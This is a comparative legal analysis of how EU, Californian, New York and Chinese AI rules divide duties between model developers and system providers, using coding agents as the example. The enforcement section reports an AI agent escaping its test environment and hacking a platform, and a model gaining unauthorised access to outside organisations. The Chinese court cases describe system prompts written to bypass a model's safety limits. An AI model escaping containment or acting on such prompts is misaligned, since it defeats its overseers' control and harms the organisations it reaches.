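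The AI Office has exclusive competence over an AI system if the same company developed both the system and the GPAI model it is based on. The rule extends to companies in the same corporate group, so a developer cannot change its regulator by moving its products to a subsidiary. The AI Office also supervises AI systems that are part of very large online platforms and search engines. These powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence*.

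National authorities remain responsible for several kinds of AI system even if one company provides both the model and the system. These include systems related to regulated products such as medical devices, systems for critical infrastructure, certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions, and systems used in the administration of justice.

Applied to coding agents, the division looks like this:

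| Case | Who supervises the model | Who supervises the system |
|---|---|---|
| The developer sells an agent built on its own model | AI Office | AI Office |
| A subsidiary of the developer sells the agent | AI Office | AI Office |
| An unrelated software company sells the agent | AI Office | National authority of a member state |
| An unrelated business uses any of these agents | AI Office | National authority, as regards that business's own duties |

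In the first two cases, one regulator can trace a problem from the agent's tools back to the model's weights. In the third, a national authority that finds a dangerous agent may need the AI Office to investigate the cause. Two agents with the same model and similar scaffolds can therefore have different regulators, depending on who owns the company that wrote the scaffold.

The European Parliament and Council of the EU also gave the AI Office stronger investigative powers over the systems it supervises. Its officials can enter business premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms. They can also order a company to preserve data and provide access to its systems. The Commission's 2025 guidelines do not include entering premises in their list of powers over GPAI models. When a company sells its own agent, the AI Office may therefore have more ways to investigate the agent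 than the model inside it, although an inspection must concern the duties on systems.

Funding may be the tighter limit. The amended Act requires "adequate resources" for the AI Office but subjects this requirement to the EU's normal budget procedure, so it does not guarantee a specific budget or number of staff.

### Fines and dates

A provider of a GPAI model can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to most breaches of the rules for systems. The maximum is 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices and 1% or €7.5 million for giving authorities misleading information. If a small or medium-sized company breaks the rules for systems, its maximum fine is the lower of the two amounts, but the Act gives providers of GPAI models no such reduction. The AI Office can also impose daily penalties on a company that obstructs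 an investigation of a system or ignores an order.

When a model provider signs the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, the Commission focuses on whether the provider keeps its commitments, and may take those commitments into account when it sets a fine. Other providers have to show that they comply by different means and can expect more requests for information and access from the AI Office.

The dates at which the rules apply have moved apart:

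| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of GPAI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Commission's powers to enforce those duties |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for GPAI models already on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Main duties for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

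The Digital Omnibus set both high-risk dates. Without it, the rules would have applied to the listed uses from August 2026 and to the regulated products from August 2027. The European Parliament and the Council of the EU attributed the delay to late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

Legislators designed the Act for systems with a known purpose and added models near the end. The rules for models are now enforceable, but the core rules for systems have been delayed and are not. Until December 2027, an authority worried about a frontier agent will usually have to rely on the duties attached to its model.

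High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates will be exempt from these duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities are not exempt, but have until August 2030 to comply. To explain the exemption, the legislators refer to systems of the same "type and model", using "model" in the sense of a car model. The amended law therefore uses "model" in two senses without defining the word.

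### Enforcement so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. The Commission publicly confirmed the requests on 1 September. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web, puts the number of recipients at more than 30 and describes two lines of inquiry, one on safety and the other on copyright and transparency.

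Two incidents that summer made the requests more urgent. An OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. A Commission spokesman responded on 11 September that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

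In October the Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how people use their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises reporting by Euronews, adds that the companies had voluntarily supplied documents, which the AI Office found insufficient.

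Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says the central question is whether the law applies to models that escape from a test. The answer depends partly on the definition in point 63. If a model was already on the EU market, the Commission can argue that the provider's duties cover the whole lifecycle, including further testing. If the developer had not yet released it, the exclusion for research and development gives the company a serious defence, and the Commission's broad reading of "lifecycle" does not bind a court.

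The AI Office has five years to impose a fine. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft Commission procedural rules under which each of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. By early December 2026, the Commission had announced no fine or recall under the rules for models, and the Court of Justice had not ruled on what "model" means in the Act.

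## What did California's SB 1047 regulate, and what did later state laws change?

SB 1047 would have placed safety duties on anyone who trained a very large and expensive AI model, and would have extended many of those duties to copies of the model and to software built around it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also use training compute to identify frontier models. But their main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and neither law has an equivalent of SB 1047's rules on modified copies.

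### How SB 1047 defined its terms

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and legislators amended it repeatedly. The table compares the 5 June version, from the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), with the enrolled text sent to the governor, reproduced in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

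| Term | 5 June 2024 | Enrolled text |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence model | "an engineered or machine-based system" that infers how to generate outputs | No definition. A nearly identical description now defines "artificial intelligence" |
| Covered model | Trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, at a cost above $100 million | The same, plus any model made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost above $10 million |
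| Modified copies | "Derivative model": any copy, or a combination with other software, unless fine-tuning used more than 25% of the original compute | "Covered model derivative": an unmodified copy, a copy with changes other than fine-tuning, some fine-tuned copies, or a copy combined with other software |
| Developer | Whoever "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model | Whoever trains a covered model, or fine-tunes one above both limits |

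To be covered by the final version of SB 1047, a model had to exceed both a compute threshold and a $100 million cost threshold. The version that the state senate passed in May had no cost test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP and any model likely to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that the May version would have covered more models as training became more efficient, whereas the final version would have stopped covering some models as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute threshold, but only the legislature could have changed the cost threshold.

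The rules on derivatives changed most. The June text exempted derivative models from most requirements. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) noticed that a developer could therefore train a model, copy it to different hardware and claim that the copy was exempt. Its amendments made the developer responsible for both covered models and their derivatives.

A coding agent built on a covered model would have been a derivative, because it is a copy of the model combined with other software. Under the enrolled text, developers were also to assess the risks of "post-training modifications", including giving a model access to tools or data. The bill could therefore cover the scaffold, meaning the software around the model, but a software company that wrote only the scaffold had no duties, because these fell on the model's developer.

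SB 1047's clause on fine-tuned copies counts a copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 FLOP but cost more than $10 million. Oddly, this leaves out copies fine-tuned for less money. Suppose 10^26 FLOP costs $100 million, so that $10 million buys 10^25 FLOP. A copy fine-tuned with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is then a derivative, but a copy fine-tuned with 10^21 FLOP, for about $1,000, is not, although that could be enough to remove its safety training. Combining the cheaper copy with other software would arguably make it a derivative again.

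### A system called a model

In June 2024, AI researcher Jeremy Howard objected that SB 1047 applied a definition of a system to models. *The definition of ‘Artificial Intelligence’ in SB 1047* (Howard, 2024) traced the wording to AB 2885, a separate bill meant to give California's laws a single definition of "artificial intelligence". The drafters of AB 2885 had combined definitions from the US and abroad, all of which described systems.

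In *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard argued that SB 1047 could be read in two ways, both bad. The first takes the bill's definition of AI literally. The definition requires outputs that can "influence physical or virtual environments", but a model fresh from pre-training only predicts missing words, so it would not qualify. The fine-tuned products that people use would qualify, but because pre-training accounts for more than 99% of training compute, fine-tuning them would use too little compute to reach the bill's threshold. On this reading, the bill would cover almost no large models.

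On the second reading, the bill covers models on their own, and developers of large models could no longer publish their weights. Howard distinguished releasing a model (giving others its weights and code) from deploying a system that uses it. A developer can test and monitor a system it deploys, but nobody can guarantee the safety of a model before it is part of a system. Howard's example was Qwen 2 72B, a Chinese open-weight model that repeated the Communist Party's positions on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Dolphin, a version fine-tuned for about 0.03% of the original training time, gave very different answers on both. Howard argued that under a rule like the bill's 25% limit, Qwen's developer would be responsible for Dolphin's behaviour.

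Courts would probably have rejected the first reading. The definition requires only that outputs *can* influence an environment, and text can do that when someone reads it or a computer executes it. The bill would also have required courts to interpret it liberally to achieve its purposes, and a reading that exempted nearly every large model would have defeated those purposes.

The worry about open weights was better founded, even though Howard overstated the standard. The June text required "reasonable assurance", which explicitly did not mean full certainty. But the Assembly committee also doubted whether a developer could vouch for its model after other people had fine-tuned it. It cited leaked figures that put GPT-4's training at 13 trillion tokens, and OpenAI's statement that behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples. It estimated that these examples contained roughly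 200,000 tokens, or one 65-millionth of the original training data.

Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* also suggested that Meta, which published its Llama models, might be able to comply only by keeping future weights private. Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, made a similar prediction in a letter to Wiener published by the House Science Committee Democrats.

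Howard proposed replacing "covered model" with "covered system" and regulating deployment, including within the developer's own company. The threshold would count the compute of every model in the system. Howard accepted that this would help well-meaning users avoid accidents but would not stop anyone from deliberately misusing published weights. The wording therefore determined whether a developer that published weights would be held responsible for how others used them.

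### The sponsors' reply

Wiener defended the definition in a July 2024 letter to two investment firms that opposed the bill, *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (2024). According to Wiener, the definition followed President Biden's executive order, and both houses had agreed on it after consulting EU officials so that it would match the AI Act. He was responding to the complaint that the bill could cover ordinary software, and the compute and cost thresholds were a good answer to that complaint. The comparison with the AI Act does not answer Howard's objection, because the Act's similar definition is of an AI *system*.

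On open weights, Wiener replied that developers would have to be able to shut a model down only while it remained in their possession, and he repeated this to Lofgren in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024). This should have reassured developers who feared having to build a kill switch into published weights, but they would still have had to take care that derivatives did not cause catastrophes.

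A further set of amendments in August narrowed that duty. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, explained them on behalf of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors:

- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model had no duties, and no agency could lower that figure.
- Developers had to take "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, instead of giving reasonable assurance.
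- A developer was answerable only for harm that its model caused or "materially enabled", so it would not be liable if an attacker could have managed just as easily without the model.
- The state could seek civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

The enrolled text capped those penalties at 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, the caps would have been $10 million and $30 million.

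By then, legislators had also applied the disputed definition to "artificial intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence model". The bill no longer called a system a model, but it left "artificial intelligence model" undefined, even though the definition of "covered model" depended on that term. The EU's AI Act has the same gap. Legislators did not adopt Howard's main proposal, and the bill still regulated models.

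### Newsom's veto

Newsom (2024) argued in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the bill used the wrong test. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the large ones it covered, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that the bill ignored context, such as whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. It would apply strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them.

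The objection that small models can be dangerous supports testing capabilities as well as compute, while the objection about context supports regulating uses, as the EU does with high-risk systems. Regulating uses suits recruitment software better than the harms in SB 1047, which included mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous even in an ordinary chat window. Newsom was right that the bill did not distinguish between a coding agent fixing a typo and one running a power station, but its duties fell on the model's developer, not on the business using the agent for small jobs.

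Newsom remained open to state regulation when he vetoed SB 1047. He wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only approach "may well be warranted" if it was based on evidence.

### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. It mainly requires developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) and Mayer Brown (2025) set out its four main definitions, each of which builds on the one before:

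- A **foundation model** is an AI model that a developer has trained on broad data and designed to produce general output, and that people can adapt to many different tasks.
- A **frontier model** is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.
- A **frontier developer** is a person who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model.
- A **large frontier developer** is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

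SB 53 again defines "artificial intelligence model" using the OECD's wording for an AI system. Howard's objection still applies, but it matters less here because "foundation model" describes how developers train a model and what it can be adapted to do, and a bare set of weights can meet that description.

SB 53 defines a frontier model by a compute threshold, with no cost test and no regard for where the model is used. Newsom had criticised both the compute threshold and the disregard for context in SB 1047. SB 53 differs mainly in how heavy its duties are and how many companies bear all of them. A crude threshold is easier to defend when the duty is transparency, because covering a harmless model does less damage. However, a small but dangerous model is still outside the law, so SB 53 does not address Newsom's other worry.

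According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators made several concessions in the bill's last weeks to SB 53. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, and took away the Attorney General's power to adjust who counts as a covered developer. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes to the definitions each year, and the legislature will decide whether to enact them. SB 1047 would have let an agency change the compute thresholds itself.

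SB 53's penalties are much lower than those in SB 1047. They apply only to large frontier developers and are capped at $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, that maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue. The EU could fine a GPAI model provider with a turnover of €500 million up to €15 million. However, California can fine a large developer for failing to publish a required document, even if no harm has occurred.

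### New York follows California

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Hochul objected that the original bill imposed broad duties on large models "without adequate specificity". The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, bring the law close to SB 53.

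The amendments to New York's RAISE Act removed two features of the first version. That version classed a company as a "large developer" if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training such models. It also counted distilled models as frontier models at a lower cost threshold of $5 million, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* describes. New York dropped this category to match California, so distillation can again keep a capable model below the compute threshold, as it can in the EU.

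The amended RAISE Act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so it can cover a developer based in California. Unlike SB 53, it gives rulemaking and enforcement powers to a regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services, which could issue detailed rules without new legislation. New York's Attorney General can also seek penalties. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares these with the original penalties.

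| | SB 1047, enrolled text | SB 53 | RAISE Act, first version | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test for the model | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over 10^26 FLOP and $100 million | Over 10^26 FLOP |
| Extra test for the developer | None | Over $500 million revenue for the main duties | Over $100 million spent on training frontier models | Over $500 million revenue for the main duties |
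| Maximum penalty | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Status in December 2026 | Vetoed | In force | Replaced before it took effect | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

### From the model towards the developer

SB 1047 defined covered models by their size and cost, and anyone who trained one would have had all of the bill's duties for that model and its derivatives, regardless of income. Under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, a company that trains a frontier model is a frontier developer and has a few duties, but it has the rest only if its revenue is high enough.

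The shift is only partial, because neither law covers a company, however rich, that has never started to train a model above 10^26 FLOP. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of who can cause harm. A new laboratory with billions of dollars from investors and almost no customers could train one of the world's most capable models and still not be a large frontier developer, though New York's original spending test would have covered it. But the revenue test is easier to check against a company's accounts, and because it counts affiliates, a rich parent company cannot avoid it by training models in a subsidiary.

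### Modifying another company's model

SB 1047 was the only one of these laws with a specific rule for companies that modified another company's model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. A company below those thresholds had no duties, and the original developer still had to take reasonable care over derivatives of its model.

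SB 1047's compute limit for modifiers was a fixed number. It equaled 30% of the original training compute for a model at the 10^26 FLOP threshold, close to the one-third criterion in the European Commission's guidelines, but only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 FLOP. Modifiers of the largest models would therefore have become developers after using less compute than under the EU's criterion.

SB 53 has no category for derivatives. It counts later training, including fine-tuning and other material modifications, towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, as Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, explains. If a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and then uses 2 × 10^25 FLOP for reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP and the model counts as a frontier model.

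The outcome changes if a second company does the extra training. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer also requires that the person used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet the threshold. Neither company has done so alone, so neither is a frontier developer, even though their combined training produced a model above the threshold. For the same reason, a software company that trains an adapter for a frontier model takes on no duties under SB 53, and neither does someone who removes the safety training from published weights.

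The original developer is not responsible for such changes either. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 1047 would have required developers to take steps against downstream misuse, while SB 53 "does not impose downstream liability". New York's law will likely have the same results, because its amended definition of covered models conforms to California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026).

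This resolves Howard's worry about open weights in the developers' favour, because they can publish a frontier model without being responsible under these laws for what others make from it. However, SB 53 doesn't require anyone to assess a dangerous modification unless the modifier is itself training at frontier scale.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can override state AI laws, but in July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on them from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. Early in 2026, the law firm Alston & Bird expected the administration to begin a challenge within months, to prevent a patchwork of state rules.

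An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Displacing one takes an act of Congress or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. Until that happens, frontier developers have to comply with SB 53 and, from January 2027, with the RAISE Act.

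## What do China's rules attach duties to?

China's binding rules on generative AI place most duties on the company that offers a service to the public in mainland China. The rules mention models, and official tests cover them, but the duties start when a company offers the service. None of the rules in this section uses a compute threshold or has a category for frontier models.

Most of the rules come from ministries, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) contrasts China's separate rules for specific uses with the EU's single law organised by risk.

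### Recommendation and deep synthesis

The algorithm recommendation provisions, in force since March 2022, apply to companies that use certain algorithms to provide online information services. These include algorithms that personalise a feed, rank items, filter search results, assign work to drivers or generate content.

These provisions created the filing system that later rules rely on. A provider must file with the CAC within ten working days of launch if its service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The filing describes the service and the type of algorithm, and includes a self-assessment. CAC rules from 2018 apply the same phrase to forums, chat rooms, short video, live streaming and any other service that lets the public express opinions or can mobilise people to act. The duty to file therefore depends on a service's possible influence on the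 public, not on how capable its model is.

The deep synthesis provisions, in force since January 2023, cover services that use deep learning and similar techniques to generate or alter text, images, audio, video or virtual scenes. They distinguish the service provider from the "technical supporter", which supplies the technology behind the service. The provider has most of the content duties, which include technical or human review, according to the law firm Zhong Lun (2024). But technical supporters share the duties to manage training data and check algorithms, and must also file.

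One article comes close to regulating models directly. Providers and technical supporters must arrange a security assessment if they supply "models, templates and other tools" that can generate or edit faces, voices or other biometric information. The same applies to tools for generating content that may affect national security or the public interest. The duty applies to tools of any size, because it depends on what they can do.

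If a model developer supplies a model to a software company, which builds a coding agent on it and offers the agent to the public, the developer is the technical supporter and the software company is the provider. This resembles the EU's division between model providers and system providers. However, a technical supporter by definition supports a service, so a company that has only trained a model is not yet one.

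### The 2023 Interim Measures

China's main rules on generative AI are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. Seven authorities issued them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. They apply to the use of generative AI "to provide services to the public" in mainland China, according to AGORA's English text.

Article 22 of the Measures defines generative AI technology as "models and relevant technologies" that can generate content such as text or images. The Measures do not define "model". Article 22 defines a provider as an organisation or individual that uses this technology to provide a service, including through a programmable interface (API). Models are thus part of the definition of the technology, but the duties fall on the service provider.

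*《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比* (2023), a comparison of the draft and final texts of China's generative AI rules by the law firm Han Kun (汉坤律师事务所), shows that the April 2023 draft applied to "developing or using" generative AI products to serve the public. The final text refers only to using the technology to provide services, and it expressly excludes organisations that research, develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public.

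Providers must use data and foundation models from lawful sources, and they are responsible for what the service generates as if they had produced it. If they discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it. They must also explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors on request.

These duties suit a company that trains its own model and offers it as a chatbot. They fit poorly when a software company uses another company's model through an API, because the software company can block an illegal answer but cannot retrain the model or describe its training data. The deep synthesis provisions include a separate role for the model's supplier, but the Interim Measures do not. If the supplier also offers its API to the public, it is a provider as well, and both companies can have the full set of duties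 for the same agent.

The Measures refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information for penalties. Where those laws set no penalty, authorities can issue a warning or order a correction, and can suspend the service if the provider refuses to make the correction or the case is serious. If a service from abroad breaks the rules, the CAC can have other agencies take technical measures against it.

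### How filing works

Under Article 17, a provider whose service has public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithms. In practice, the CAC runs a separate filing procedure for generative AI services. The provider applies through the CAC's office in its province and submits its assessment, test questions, list of blocked keywords and rules for labelling training data. The provincial office reviews and tests the service before the CAC makes the final decision. The procedure works much like a licence, because a provider is expected to complete it before opening the service to the public.

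A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, sets out what the assessment should contain. The standard, 国家市场监督管理总局、国家标准化管理委员会's *网络安全技术 生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2025) ("Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service"), took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei Cloud helped draft it. The "T" marks a recommended standard, which is not binding by itself. But its introduction says it supports filing, so a company that ignores it would have difficulty getting a service approved.

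The standard's reference method has three tests of what the model generates:

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding unsafe content | 2,000 questions | 1,000 for human review and 1,000 for automated review | At least 90% of answers safe in each review |
| Refusing harmful requests | 500 questions | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Answering legitimate questions | 500 questions | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

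Because of the third test, a provider cannot pass by making its model refuse every sensitive question. The test's questions cover China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects.

The first test covers 31 risks. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or promoting terrorism. Nine concern discrimination, five commercial violations and seven the rights of individuals. The remaining two concern inaccurate or unhelpful answers in demanding settings such as medical services. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the first 17 risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14:

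17 × 50 + 14 × 20 = 1,130.

The provider can distribute the other 870 questions as it likes. The 90% pass mark applies to the sample as a whole, so a model could give unsafe answers to every question about one risk and still pass. If a risk accounts for 20 of the 2,000 questions, failing all of them would lower the expected score by about one percentage point. The risks mainly concern content, and the standard has no separate test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack or help someone build a weapon.

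The standard also distinguishes the model from the service. It defines model-generated content as what the model outputs directly, before any other processing, so a provider should not rely on an output filter to reach the 90% mark. Keyword lists and classifiers that screen users' inputs appear in a separate chapter on safety measures for the service. These filters are therefore outside the model even if they are neural networks, a point on which Sun and colleagues were inconsistent. It is less clear whether a tester should remove the system prompt, since it influences the output rather than processing it afterwards. The standard does not define "model", although it does define "classification model".

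After an important update to the model, the provider has to organise another security assessment. The provider does most of the assessment itself, although the standard also serves as a reference for authorities and outside assessors.

### Apps built on a filed model

A company whose product directly calls another company's filed model, through an API or by other means, can register the product with a local office, which is simpler than filing. In January 2025, the CAC announced that 302 generative AI services had completed filing and another 105 apps or functions had completed registration by the end of 2024. An app must also display the name of the model and its filing or registration number.

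A software company that builds a coding agent by adding a system prompt and tools to a filed model can therefore register locally. If it trains an adapter and runs the modified model itself, it no longer calls the filed model directly, so it would probably have to file separately. This distinction roughly matches the boundary that Sun and colleagues draw around trained parameters. It is practical because it spares small companies from repeating the model's tests. But the lighter procedure also covers adding a system prompt that undoes much of the model's safety training.

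An app built on an unfiled foreign model cannot use local registration. The standard's predecessor, *生成式人工智能服务安全基本要求* (2024), a technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee (TC260), required providers that relied on a third party's foundation model to use a filed one. The 2025 standard does not repeat that requirement, but the Interim Measures still require foundation models to have a lawful source, and local registration is still limited to products that use filed models.

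### The AlienChat case

AlienChat was a companion app in which users talked to AI characters. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) reports that its two developers created it in May 2023 and connected it to foreign language models without a security assessment or registration. When police arrested the developers in April 2024, the app had 116,000 registered users, of whom 24,000 paid. Investigators sampled 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying users and classified 3,618 segments (29%), from 141 of those users, as obscene.

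According to South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* (2026), defence lawyer Zhou Xiaoyang argued that foreign models at the time were prone to generating sexual content, and said technical experts had testified to this. He said his client had edited the system prompt only to make the model more intelligent and better at meeting users' emotional needs. Zhou also argued that users had steered their private chats towards sex, and that the company "didn't develop the base model".

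The Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai found that the developers had written system prompts to bypass the model's ethical limits, including a statement that explicit sexual content was allowed. The developers' review process checked the characters' backgrounds but not the conversations, and they promoted popular characters through rankings and rewards. The court cited the Interim Measures for the principle that a service provider has a producer's responsibility for generated content. In September 2025 it sentenced one developer to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

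The defence and the court could both be right about the facts, because a model may tend to produce sexual content and a system prompt may make it do so much more often. Testing the same model with and without the prompt, and the same prompt on other models, could separate the two effects. Zhou asked the appeal court for experiments to check whether identical prompts would necessarily produce pornographic content. The court adjourned in January 2026 to consider expert evidence and held a second hearing in May.

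On 3 December 2026, the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court gave its final judgment. It kept both sentences but changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material for profit, according to *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (刘, 2026) in *The Beijing News*. Prosecutors had charged the developers with disseminating the material, and the first court had changed the offence to producing it. Neither this article nor 扬子晚报's *“国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判* (2026) gives the appeal court's reasoning, so it is not known how the judges answered the argument about the foreign models.

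Sun and colleagues present the case as a dispute over the distinction between model and system, which the system's developers lost. That describes the first judgment well, but identifying who was responsible under Chinese law did not require that distinction. The developers offered the service, so they were its provider under the Interim Measures. The origin of the capability mattered to a separate question, whether the developers' own actions had caused the obscene content.

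Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, has objected that such developers only supply a tool and at most help users, whom nobody has charged. A court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, rejected a similar argument in a case described in 法治日报's *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026). The six defendants had used system prompts and other techniques to bypass a model's safeguards and sell sexual chats and images. They pointed out that users chose the characters and entered the instructions. The court replied that users could act only within a framework the defendants had built, which gave the defendants substantive control over the output. It sentenced them to terms ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months. Nobody appealed, so the judgment is final.

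A judge in the Yuyao case said the defendants had "trained" the model into a criminal tool, and the Shanghai court used similar language about AlienChat. Writing a system prompt is not training in the technical sense, because it doesn't change the model's weights. The loose wording did no harm in these cases, since both courts also described what the defendants had done. It would be a problem in a law that gave different duties to those who train a model and those who configure a system.

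### What has changed since 2025

The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. A new article commits the state to supporting AI research, training data and computing infrastructure, and to strengthening risk monitoring and safety supervision. The article gives regulators a basis in national legislation for further rules, but it does not require developers to test their models or file them with regulators. The amendments also raised the maximum fine for the most serious breaches of network security duties to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million).

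In September 2025, TC260 and China's national internet emergency centre published version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*. The risks it covers include loss of human control over AI and the misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, so it is closer to Western discussions of frontier risk than the filing tests are. It also proposes grading risks by the setting in which people use the AI, the AI's level of intelligence and the scale of its use. However, the framework is guidance, and companies cannot be fined for ignoring it.

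In December 2025, the CAC published draft rules on human-like interactive services. They covered products that imitate human personality and communication and interact emotionally with the public, as AlienChat did. Under the draft, a provider would have to carry out a security assessment when it launched such a service, and again if the service reached one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds were based on user numbers rather than computing operations.

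A broader change may come from the revision of the 2000 Measures for Internet Information Services. 央视新闻's *涉网络AI、未成年人保护等 新管理办法草案征求意见* (2026) describes a draft on which the CAC invited comments until 2 August 2026. The draft would require official approval for internet information services and a security assessment for those with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilisation. Wang Limei, a law professor, noted that such services now include agents. The draft would put the assessment duty into a State Council regulation, which ranks above ministry rules, but would still attach the duty to a service.

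### Official documents on agents

In May 2026, the CAC and two other authorities issued *Implementation Opinions* on AI agents. Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026) calls the document a set of guidelines and describes agents as key forms of AI products and services. The *Opinions* define an agent as an "intelligent system" capable of autonomous perception, memory, decision-making, interaction and execution, according to Caixin's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. In *智能体加速落地，“数字员工”走进千行百业* (周, 王 and 李, 2026), a government researcher lists the same abilities and calls a large model the agent's foundation.

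This wording treats an agent as a system that includes its scaffold. In March 2026, Osmond and Jego found no widely adopted, binding legal definition of agentic AI. The Opinions do not provide one, because they are a policy document.

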